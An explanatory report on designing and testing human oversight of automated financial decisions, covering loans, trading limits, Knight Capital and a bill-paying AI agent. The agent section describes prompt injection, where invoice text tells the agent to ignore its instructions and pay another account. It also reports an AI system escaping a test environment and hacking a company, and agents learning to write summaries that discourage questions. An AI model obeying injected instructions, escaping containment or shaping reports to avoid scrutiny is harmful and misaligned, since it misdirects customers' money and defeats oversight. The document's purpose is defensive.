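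The bank can lower the payment agent's risk before it considers human reviewers. If the agent can pay only suppliers the business has already approved, and no more than £200 a day in total, a mistake costs much less and the money is easier to recover. The bank might then require human approval only for adding a supplier or exceeding the limit. Requiring the business owner to approve every £15 bill would add a lot of work and little safety. But if the bank later raises the limit to £20,000 because customers find the lower one inconvenient, it makes the use riskier, even if the agent's code stays the same.

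## Choosing where the human acts, from loans to trading and AI agents

Once a firm has graded a system for harm to individuals and for harm from a widespread fault, it has to choose when people act and what they can change. Many systems can do both kinds of harm, so firms usually combine several of these placements:

| Where a person acts | What this can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the decision policy | An unsuitable model, a badly chosen cut-off | Mistakes in single files; conditions that change after the approval |
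| Deciding cases in a referral band | Errors in cases near the cut-off or with a listed warning sign | Errors in every other case |
| Approving transactions above a value limit | Large single errors | Many small errors; a large sum split into small ones |
| Checking a sample after the decision | Common errors, including those nobody complains about | Rare errors; harm that has already happened |
| Hearing appeals | Errors that the affected person notices and contests | Errors in that person's favour; people who don't complain |
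| Stopping the system | A fault that is still spreading | Everything that happened before the stop |

### How the placements work

Policy approval makes the most of a reviewer's time, because one approved rule can decide thousands of cases. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that makes recommendations on financial stability, included an example in its June 2026 consultation report on AI. According to the summary by Freas, Werry and Simon in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, a large bank built an agentic system that monitors more than 80 million signals a day and proposes new rules for detecting fraud. People review each rule before the bank uses it. The system now produces 75% of the bank's card fraud rules, and it helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period in 2025.

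A reviewer can understand a rule that holds first payments over £900 to newly opened accounts, and can test it on past payments. But MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation*, one of the replies the FSB published, asks how the bank would notice rules that each seem plausible but together distort the results. If ten rules each stop a different 0.2% of honest payments, together they stop 2%. The bank therefore needs to test all the rules together whenever it adds one.

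Policy approval is useful only if the reviewer can refuse it. In another of the FSB's examples, a bank built a machine learning model for trading and expected it to outperform the existing one, but it did not do so consistently in tests. Its training data also did not represent the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. MSP Advisory consider this the most instructive case in the report because the control changed the outcome.

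A value limit works well for payments because the payment system can check the amount without relying on the software that requested the payment. If a bank requires a second approval above £10,000, a thief can avoid it by sending six payments of £9,900, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total. Value is a worse guide to which loan refusals need human review, because turning down a £300 emergency loan can hurt someone more than turning down £20,000 for a car.

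A firm that checks a sample has to choose cases at random from all the automatic decisions, including approvals. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. With 300 cases, the chance falls to about 5%. Even then, the sample helps only if the checkers recognise the errors.

A stop control needs something to take over from the system it stops. The FSB describes a range of options, from a complete shutdown to a gradual return from automatic to human operation. A lender might go back to an older scorecard and send large loans to underwriters. If it has no spare underwriters, stopping the model also stops the lending, and managers will hesitate to use the control.

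### The FSB's Sound Practice 10

The FSB's consultation offered 12 non-binding sound practices for financial institutions to choose from. Under Sound Practice 10, institutions would fit human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use, and oversight is meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is a useful addition to the legal tests, which concentrate on competence and authority. An underwriter who is free to overrule the model but loses her bonus if she works slowly has little reason to examine a file closely.

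The FSB lists six common forms of oversight. In "human-in-the-loop" oversight, a person approves every decision. The FSB suggests this may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. In "human-on-the-loop" oversight, a person intervenes periodically or only when necessary, for example when the system reports low confidence in its output. A lender's use of a referral band falls under this form, although the underwriter who must decide a referred application is in the loop for that case. "Human-in-command" corresponds to a human over the loop.

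The other three forms are a kill switch, "contestability" (appeals and redress) and "AI-in-the-loop", in which software helps people monitor other software, for instance by alerting them. The example given for contestability is a customer who appeals against a loan refusal because she suspects bias. A lender should not limit appeals to suspected bias, because an applicant can rarely tell from her own refusal whether a model is biased, but she can often see that the lender has the wrong figure for her income.

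Sound Practice 10 also covers how a firm runs its oversight. The people who monitor a system after launch should not be those who designed it. The firm should record overrides and investigate reviewers who approve everything or who overrule the system so often that it must be faulty. It should also define when it will switch from one form of oversight to another. For example, a lender could have underwriters review every refusal in a new model's first month, move to a sample if they find few errors, and return to full review if successful appeals double.

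This is sensible advice, but MSP Advisory objects that the FSB's non-binding language, its menu of optional practices and its repeated references to proportionality together let a firm justify adopting almost none of them. It would require every high-risk use to have limits written in advance, independent challenge, a named executive who accepts the remaining risk, and records that an outsider can check. Proportionality would affect only how thoroughly a firm applies each requirement. This is better than treating every control as optional, though national regulators would have to impose the requirements because the FSB cannot bind firms.

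The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the guidance now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses of agents, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) also reports the recommendation on approval triggers. The FSB dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager should not count on an agent to query a strange instruction as an experienced employee would.

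### A loan that escapes the referral band

The online lender described at the start approves applications with a default probability below 8%, refuses those above 12% and refers the rest to an underwriter. Suppose an applicant's true probability of default is 6%. With the same profit and loss figures as before, her loan has an expected profit of £240. But her file includes someone else's missed payments, so the model scores her at 15%. At that score the loan has an expected loss of £300, and the system refuses it.

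If the same mistake had raised her score only to 11%, an underwriter would have opened the file and might have noticed that the missed payments came from an address where she had never lived. Nobody opened the file because the mistake raised her score further than that. Approvals can also go unchecked. A fraudster with forged payslips might score 3%, for an apparent profit of £420, and receive the money without anyone examining the payslips.

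A wider band would catch some of these cases. If the lender referred everything up to 16%, an underwriter would see the applicant's file, along with every other application between 12% and 16%. An applicant with a mistaken score of 20% would still get an automatic refusal. The randomised car-loan experiment suggests that the extra reviews may do more harm than good if the underwriters have only the same file.

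The lender can instead refer cases to an underwriter based on facts that do not depend on the score. It might refer an application when one credit agency's report shows missed payments and another's does not, when the income on the form doesn't match the applicant's bank transactions, or when the applicant belongs to a group that hardly appears in the training data. These conditions give the underwriter something specific to investigate, but they can miss errors, for example when two agencies have copied the same mistake from the same source.

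### The objection about independence

Replying to the FSB's consultation in July 2026, Shankar S pointed out in *Response to Consultation* that many of the FSB's examples rely on the system to trigger its own supervision. A person steps in when the system reports low confidence, or when a chatbot's analysis of a conversation detects a frustrated customer. But "a system that is confidently wrong will not summon its own supervisor," an objection that applies directly to referral bands.

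Shankar S, a governance and risk adviser, proposes checking whether each form of oversight depends on the system being overseen to alert a person, inform them, or let them interrupt or override it. If it does, he says, the firm should treat that oversight as part of the system and compensate with other controls. He adds that if many firms rely on confidence scores from the same model, a fault in those scores could cause them all to miss a problem at the same time.

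The objection is correct about the applicant with the 15% score. It is less convincing where it treats every confidence score as the system's assessment of itself. The trigger still comes from the model, but a lender can check credit scores against what borrowers later do. If it makes 2,000 loans with a score of 5%, about 100 should default. If 200 default, the scores are too low, and the lender can correct them or move the band.

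That check has serious limits. Loans take months or years to default, and by then conditions may have changed. The check tests averages, so 100 defaults in 2,000 loans can be exactly what the lender expected even though one borrower's file is wrong. Above all, it leaves out refused applicants, since only funded loans can default. The lender could lend to a small random selection of these applicants to test how accurate their scores are, if it will accept some losses.

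The information a human reviewer sees is at least as important as what triggers the review. Freas and colleagues describe a midsize bank that used generative AI to write the narrative part of credit proposals. Drafting time fell from over a day to 15 minutes, but the tool extracted financial data with about 80% accuracy. If each figure has an 80% chance of being right and errors are independent, a narrative with ten figures has about an 11% chance of containing no errors. An underwriter who reads the narrative without the accounts behind it can be misled by the tool she is supposed to check, even if she has full authority to decide.

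Complete independence is impossible, since an underwriter will nearly always use some of the data the model used. The objection does not depend on it. Shankar S would leave the FSB's list of forms unchanged. The lender should keep the referral band as an easy way to find close cases, and use outside comparisons, random samples and appeals to find mistakes the model makes confidently.

MSP Advisory extend the argument to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. They would require the monitor to use a different family of models, different training data as far as possible and, where the market allows, a different supplier. They would also track how often the two systems disagree. People would investigate the monitored system if the two disagreed very often, and the monitor if they disagreed very rarely.

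MSP Advisory's supporting case is a composite, so it illustrates the method without showing that it works. Models from different suppliers may also have learned the same mistakes from similar data, and two good systems should often agree. The composite also includes a more clearly independent check, in which simple software compares the figures in a document with the original accounts without using a language model.

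### Trading limits and the Knight Capital loss

In trading, a person often has no time to judge individual decisions. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading therefore requires investment firms to check orders automatically before sending them to a market. Price collars block orders priced outside a set range, such as an offer to pay €70 for a share that trades at €50. Other limits cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages the firm sends. The firm must also set market and credit risk limits based on its capital and risk tolerance.

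After an algorithm has applied its strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm may send an order that a control has blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

The regulation also requires a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop the right one. Compliance staff must be able to use the kill function themselves or reach someone who can. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

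Automated trading can go wrong much faster than people can react, as it did at Knight Capital, a large American broker, on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers before trading that day, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of the eight. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. On the server without the new software, the switch activated Power Peg again.

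Power Peg was meant to send small orders to the market until it had filled a customer's larger order. A change Knight had made years earlier stopped it from detecting when the larger order was complete, so it kept sending small orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had people who could intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the trouble began, staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. That activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions relied on a person to notice trouble and did not display the limits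 that person was supposed to enforce.

Trades averaged nearly 1,500 a second, so an alert that arrived after five seconds would have come more than 7,000 trades late. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning. If those positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

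A limit on the size of each order would probably not have helped, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares. A limit on repeated orders or on the total position could have stopped the orders almost at once if Knight had connected it to the system. A kill function could have stopped new trades, but it cancels only orders that have not yet gone through, so Knight would have kept the shares it had already bought. When trading is this fast, the useful human decision therefore comes before trading starts, when someone chooses the limits and makes sure they work.

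These limits have to be tight enough to constrain trading. The EU rules require a firm to have certain controls, but largely let the firm choose the numbers. A trader who finds a position limit inconvenient may persuade a manager to raise it until it would stop only a disaster. Someone whose profits depend on the limit should therefore not be the one who sets it.

### An AI agent that pays bills

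A trading desk may not trade unless it can state its limits in advance. MSP Advisory apply the same rule to AI agents, arguing that a firm should not use an agent for high-risk work until the firm can write down what the agent may do, what it may not do and when it must ask. For an agent that pays bills, this means choosing its permissions, value limits, approval points and records.

Suppose a catering company lets its bank's agent pay suppliers. The agent may read invoices and create payments, but only to 30 suppliers whose bank details the owner has approved. It cannot add a supplier, change those details or raise its own limits. The FSB recommends giving each agent only the permissions it needs and its own identifier, so that staff can tell which agent did what. It also suggests restricting an agent's direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out some payments.

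The bank's payment system, rather than the agent, must enforce these rules. An invoice can contain hidden instructions to ignore the agent's original ones and pay someone else, which is known as prompt injection. This attack may succeed if the only limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, but a payment system that rejects any account not on the list will block the payment even if the agent follows the hidden text. Regulators have reason to worry about weaker barriers. CNA reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

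The value limits might be £500 for one payment and £1,500 for the day. The daily limit and how often the owner checks the account determine how much she can lose before she notices something wrong. If she checks once a week, the agent can wrongly pay out up to £10,500, compared with £1,500 if she checks every evening. A bank can therefore offer a higher limit to a customer who checks more often without increasing the possible loss.

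The owner has to approve any payment above the limit and any new supplier or change of bank details. Suppose an email that seems to come from her fish supplier asks for £480 to be paid into a new account. The amount is within the limit, so a rule based on value alone would let the agent pay it, but the change of account means the owner has to approve it. The bank should then show her the original email and the old and new account details. A message that only repeats the agent's summary, such as "regular supplier, updated details", would give her no independent reason to be suspicious. For a very large payment, the FSB suggests that two people approve it.

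Finally, the bank needs a record of each action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which covers the data an agent may see, from action control, which covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. It proposes an auditable record that links the source data to the recommendation, the decision, the action and its effect. In the caterer's case, the record would include the invoice, the payment request, the rule that allowed the payment or the person who approved it, and the bank's confirmation.

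An agent's own explanation cannot replace this record. MSP Advisory describes such explanations as unverified self-report, because a language model's account of its steps may differ from the steps it followed. A reliable record lets the owner prove that the agent paid the same invoice twice and helps the bank find other customers with the same problem, but it does not stop a bad payment.

PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that new tools or prompts can change what an agent does, so the bank has to review these controls along with the grade. If the bank connects the caterer's agent to her email so that it can chase missing invoices, the agent can also send messages in her name, which the payment limits don't control.

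### Why more approvals may not help

Making a person approve more of an unpredictable agent's actions is the usual response, but it has a weakness that the FCA has seen in AI Live Testing, a programme for firms putting AI systems into use. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the programme's two phases. In the first, FCA staff and the firm examine the system, its data and its controls. In the second, they assess how the firm tests and monitors the system in a controlled live market. The firm does all the testing, and the FCA gives feedback without approving the system.

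The programme found that a firm cannot test all the relevant paths an agent might take before deploying it. An agent that takes ten steps, with four options at each, has more than a million possible paths. Firms often fall back on human control, but the programme found this to be a limited way of verifying everything an agent might do. The post gives no figures to support these findings, which rest on the informed judgement of people who have worked with firms.

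A firm can test a fixed limit more easily than it can test an agent. Staff can check that the payment system rejects anything over £500 by sending it a £501 payment. They do not need to know which of the million paths led to the request. Such tests cover only harms that someone can turn into a clear rule. A £300 bill for fish would pass the limit whether or not the caterer had ordered the fish.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approval requests can even make people worse at reviewing an agent's work. An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than users can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users get used to saying yes and stop paying attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. The psychologist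 Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automation in 1983. The better a system works, the less practice its operators get at handling failures.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. A tired user approves a confident, simple summary more readily than a complicated one, so the agent could learn to write summaries that discourage questions. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

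Their remedy is to ask people less often and support them better. An agent should be free to act alone within a defined area but must stop for explicit verification before a consequential step. It can also finish a group of related actions and present them together. A caterer who sees the day's 12 proposed payments on one screen may notice two bills for the same delivery, which she would probably miss if the requests arrived hours apart. Employers should give reviewers breaks, move them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.

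Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they learned to use search engines sensibly, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They argue that better explanations won't solve the problem either, because a tired user won't read them closely and may trust the agent more just because it provides them. They also doubt that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary, partly because users want different things and a flexible system will sometimes misjudge what a user wants.

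Much of the position paper's evidence comes from software development, writing and other work outside finance. Bank staff who review payments under strict procedures may stay more attentive than a programmer who wants to finish a task, but the same difficulty applies in finance. If the caterer gets 60 approval requests a week and 59 are routine, she has little reason to expect that the next one is dangerous. Requiring her approval only for new suppliers, changed details and large sums would give her fewer requests, and each would be more likely to need her attention.

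The drawback of this design is that an owner who approves only three unusual payments a week will know less about her normal bills, which makes the unusual ones harder to judge. Paying the bills herself now and then would help. A bank's reviewers need regular practice without the system as part of their job, and the bank has to pay for that time.

### Whether setting limits counts as human primacy

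In trading and automatic payments, people increasingly set limits and leave individual decisions to software. Some would argue that they still have the final say. The caterer had time to think when she chose which suppliers the agent could pay and how much, and she can change the limits or turn the agent off. These limits control the agent more reliably than a hurried tap on "approve" for each bill would. Knight's staff were present throughout the 45 minutes, but a working $2 million limit would have given them more control.

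The opposing view is that a limit only caps the possible harm. Within it, the software decides who receives the money, and no person has judged whether that decision is right. The OECD's description of AI as a "decision-aid instead of decision-maker" does not fit an agent that pays 12 bills on its own. People may also lose control of the limits, because each increase seems small and convenient, and the managers who approve it may not understand what the system can do under a higher limit.

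Both answers are partly right, and which matters more depends on whose interests are at stake. A trading firm that limits its own positions risks mainly its own money, and no customer is waiting for someone to consider her case. The firm keeps the final say in the ways that matter to it, as long as the limits actually block orders. The caterer also sets limits on her own money, but she needs a way to dispute a payment if the bank's agent ignores them.

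A refused loan applicant is in a different position because the lender sets the limits, but she is harmed when the system makes a mistake within them. She cannot raise her own score or turn off the model. A carefully chosen cut-off gives humans control over lending in general, but it does not give her anyone who can decide that her own refusal was wrong. The lender needs to add a person with that power, who must be able to act before the decision takes effect if a later correction would come too late.

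## Testing whether human review works

A reviewer who can change a refusal protects the applicant only if she notices that the refusal is wrong. Lenders usually record who signed a decision and whether that person agreed with the system, but these records don't show how many wrong decisions the reviewer missed. A lender has to look for those errors itself.

### How review becomes nominal

Suppose an underwriter checks the refusals that a credit model recommends. Each file opens with the score and the word "refuse". The model was right the last 50 times she read a file closely, so she starts looking for reasons to agree and stops reading once she finds one. This is automation bias, and it often develops because a system's good record leads people to trust it. It can lead reviewers to confirm a wrongful refusal because the system recommended it, or to leave a forged payslip unopened because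 the system raised no alert. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 research review that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training or instructions do not prevent it.

An underwriter who resists this habit may still lack time. With 200 files and a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each, enough to read the application form but not three months of bank transactions. She may also lack the one detail that would reveal the mistake, for instance if her screen shows two missed payments but not the address attached to them. Or she may spot the mistake but be unable to correct it because only a manager can overrule the system, and the refusal goes out before the manager replies.

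A lender can get its reviewers to agree with nearly every automated decision without telling them to, because disagreeing can carry penalties that are hard to see. If a reviewer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the loss appears under her name, but if she confirms a wrongful refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and nobody learns of the mistake. Overriding may also take a form and a written justification, while confirming takes one click.

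### A test with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals stop an AI system from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is the full report, and *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by the same team, also describes the experiment.

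The researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to imitate work. Each also received 100 units of experimental money to imitate a loan, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict both results from personal characteristics, including gender and nationality in a "generic" model but leaving them out of a "fair" one.

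In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each made 12 choices between two applicants. The researchers gave 474 of them the fair model's advice, 477 the generic model's advice and 460 no advice. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose performed well. The researchers also warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and these participants could see how gender and nationality affected each grade.

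The warning made little difference, since participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without advice, they slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet participants did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, although this probably overstates the benefit because the models had learned from the same pool of applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than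 automation bias.

That explains why two Commission summaries seem to conflict although both are accurate. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, and EU Policy Lab (2025) that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. The professionals took little advice from either model, but what they took from the generic one was enough to change whom they favoured. A bank that worries only about staff following the AI too readily could miss this effect.

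The conference paper also concludes that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices. Its results only partly support this. Participants who preferred men or Germans did choose them more often, but this preference had about the same influence with either model as without one.

### Older experiments on loans and other decisions

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked lay people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, or whether criminal defendants would break their release conditions, with or without a risk score. The score improved their predictions, but participants could not tell how accurate they or the score had been, and they did not rely on the score less when it performed badly.

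In a 2021 experiment, Green and Chen asked 2,140 lay people to make predictions and also decisions, such as whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made them more averse to risk, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. Testing predictions alone would not have shown that change, because a person can estimate the risk more accurately and still give it too much weight.

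In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Humanwashing* how much the result depended on the task and the partners. Combinations lost accuracy in decision tasks but gained in tasks where people created something. They did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but tended to gain when the person was better.

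This comparison sets a high standard, because a lender may not know in advance whether its underwriters or its model is better at a given type of case. The combinations generally did better than people alone. The meta-analysis also covered studies only up to mid-2023, so it offers little evidence about reviewers who work with current language models. It still undermines the assumption that adding a person to a good model must improve the decision.

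### What these experiments can show about bank staff

In a laboratory, researchers can change one feature, such as whether the advice uses gender, and keep everything else the same, which a bank can rarely do with real customers. The Joint Research Centre also recruited people who work in banking, so its results can't be put down to participants' inexperience.

But its bankers made 12 choices for an average payment of €4.40, and they could not call an applicant, ask for a document or decline both candidates. Bank staff who can do these things may catch more errors, or they may catch fewer because of conditions that a session of 12 choices cannot reproduce, such as boredom after thousands of files or fear of a manager's reaction. The follow-up interviews, with 13 participants, give some idea of that pressure. Participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to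 challenge its guidelines. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well.

A laboratory result is therefore a good reason for a bank to test its reviewers, but it can't show what share of the model's mistakes they catch. Results from other banks have a similar limit, because a reviewer's performance depends on her screen, her workload and the mistakes made by the model she reviews.

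### The OCC's criteria for real oversight

Greenberg Traurig write that, under the OCC's November 2026 framework, a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity, and the authority to reject, modify, pause or halt an action. A bank may undermine its own oversight if it asks staff for a high volume of approvals or gives the people monitoring a system too little time to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the amount of human involvement may depend on a use's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume.

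A system that decides more cases can do more harm, which is a reason for closer oversight, but more cases also leave the same staff less time to review each one. A bank that doubles the number of applications it handles without adding reviewers has weakened its review, even if its procedures have not changed.

PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), citing an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that a person who just clicks "approve" does not count as real oversight. The framework is not binding, but an examiner can ask a bank to show that its reviewers do more than that.

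In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar position in September 2026 and added a condition. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the committee's view that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an opinion that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. An underwriter who sees the score before she opens the file would have trouble meeting that standard, however much authority she has. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, would also test whether the affected person can contest the result. The OCC's criteria cover the reviewer's position but not the affected person.

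### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human without showing what the human achieves. The word is based on "greenwashing", the term for misleading environmental claims. They argue that firms can benefit legally from such language, because a firm that can point to a person somewhere in the process may avoid duties that apply to fully automated systems.

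They also object to the word "loop". A remotely controlled robot sends sensor information to its operator, who sends commands back, so the person is part of a real loop. A loan decision has no such return path, so the phrase "human in the loop" can suggest a degree of control that nobody has designed into the system.

Their paper is an argument about language and does not measure how many firms make empty claims. It also goes too far in repeating Green's 2022 claim that no empirical evidence shows an improvement from human oversight, because the trade creditors who could adjust a model's credit limits reduced late payment, at least for customers with thin records. But the paper is right to tell readers to ask what effect the human in the loop has, and who has measured it, when a firm mentions one.

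The OCC (2026) makes such a claim in a footnote to its framework. It discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. That statement would be true whether the human spent ten minutes or ten days on it.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations a day, of which ten (5%) are wrong, and reviewers override two (1%). Even if both overrides are right, eight errors get through, so reviewers catch at most 20% of the errors. In general, the share of errors caught cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

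This looks like proof that the review is failing, but the proof depends on knowing the error rate. With two overrides among 200 cases, the possibilities vary widely:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong cases among 200 | Most errors that two overrides can correct | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 5% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |

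The lowest possible catch rate is zero in every row, because both overrides may have reversed correct recommendations. A high override rate is no better evidence that review works, since reviewers who make 20 overrides a day could miss all ten errors and reverse 20 correct recommendations. A bank that sets a target for overrides will get more of them, but it can't be sure that they correct errors.

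### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' luggage. A lender might use the following procedure.

A tester from outside the lending team collects real mistakes from successful appeals, complaints and loans that went bad. These might include another person's missed payments, an income with a misplaced digit, and a forged payslip. The tester builds files around these mistakes, and senior underwriters agree on the right decision for each before the test begins. The tester also checks that the reviewer's normal screen shows enough information to reveal the mistake. If it doesn't, the lender has found a fault before testing any reviewers.

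The files then go into the ordinary queue. Reviewers know that the lender runs such tests but cannot tell which files are part of one. The system must intercept decisions on the test files so that no real person receives a refusal and no invented borrower receives money.

The tester should plant errors in only a small share of files, because people search harder when they expect to find something. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for objects in images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a lender planted errors in half its files for one afternoon, its reviewers could catch a larger share than they would in normal work. Planting two errors among 200 files a day would still give the tester 40 in four working weeks.

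If reviewers catch 26 of the 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 65%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 78%. A lender that had set a minimum of 60% could not yet tell whether its reviewers meet it. With four times as many planted errors (160) and the same catch rate, the interval would be about half as wide, from 57% to 72%.

The average can also hide a weakness in catching one type of error. The 40 errors might consist of 20 wrongful refusals, of which reviewers caught 17, and 20 wrongful approvals, of which they caught 9. These reviewers protect applicants fairly well but the lender badly, so additional general training would be a poor response.

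The test must also count correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly overturn. Suppose the lender includes 400 files whose recommendations a panel has confirmed, and reviewers overturn 12 of them, or 3%. If the model is wrong in 5% of real cases, then among 1,000 recommendations the reviewers would correct about 33 of the 50 errors but overturn about 29 of the 950 correct decisions. Hours of work would reduce errors by only about four. If the true catch rate were 50%, at the lower end of the interval, reviewers would correct 25 errors and introduce 29, so customers as a group would receive more wrong decisions than if the model had decided alone.

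Planted errors can test only for mistakes that someone has thought of, and experienced staff may learn to recognise invented files. Managers who punish individuals for missed errors will also encourage them to query everything during a test. The results are more useful for deciding how to change the work than for punishing individuals.

### Other checks on the same reviewers

The lender also needs to know about errors that nobody planted. It can draw a random sample of real cases and ask a second underwriter to decide each one without seeing the score or the earlier decision. The second underwriter should be free to call the applicant or ask for documents. Where the two decisions differ, a small panel examines the file. The sample should include automatic approvals and refusals as well as reviewed cases, so that the lender can also estimate the error rate missing from the override log.

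Such a sample can show how strongly the score influences people. Suppose underwriters disagree with the recommendation in 12% of cases when they cannot see it, but in only 1% when they can. Seeing the recommendation is then changing many of their decisions. Whether that is bad depends on which decisions were right, and the panel may well find that the model's were. But the lender could no longer claim that its underwriters reach the same conclusions independently.

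Next, the lender should compare override rates by group, since the Joint Research Centre's professionals tended to favour applicants from their own country. If reviewers reverse 6% of refusals for applicants with local names and 2% for those with foreign names, they may be applying different standards, or the model may make more mistakes about the first group. The lender can distinguish between these explanations by planting pairs of files identical except for the name. It needs a lawful basis for any comparison that uses sensitive data.

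Time per case is easy to measure but can be misread. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 200 files a day need about 33 hours of work, or nearly five people working seven-hour days. A lender with only two reviewers can tell without testing that they cannot review every file properly. Its logs may also show that a reviewer confirmed a refusal after eight seconds without opening a document. A long review time is weaker evidence of care than a very short one is of carelessness, because the reviewer may have left the file open while away.

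Finally, the lender should test whether people can stop the system. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that American examiners now ask banks about kill switches in routine examinations. The lender can test its switch with an unannounced drill, preferably on a Friday evening, by telling the person on duty that the model has begun refusing everyone in one postcode. It then measures the time until the last automatic decision. If the system decides 2,000 cases an hour and the person needs 45 minutes to find a manager with the right password, 1,500 applicants get a decision in the meantime. Steptoe adds that staff may need to restrict an agent's permissions and contain what it has already done, so the drill should continue until they have found the affected cases.

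### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Making the reviewer decide before she sees the score is the remedy that best fits the psychology. She records a provisional decision, sees the recommendation, and then confirms or changes her decision. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first in a 2021 experiment, in which 199 participants chose ingredients for healthier meals. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and the results may not apply to mortgage decisions.

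Having reviewers decide before they see the score takes more time and can preserve their mistakes. The randomised car-loan experiment found that underwriters did worse than the machine on complex cases, so an underwriter who sticks to her first impression may reject good advice. A lender could try the method on half its referred cases for a month and plant the same errors in both halves. It would also gain a record of every case in which the score changed the reviewer's mind.

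Explanations are more popular with suppliers, but they have a poor record of reducing automation bias. Vaccaro and her colleagues found no significant benefit from adding them, and professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study accepted discriminatory advice even though the screen showed the influence of gender and nationality.

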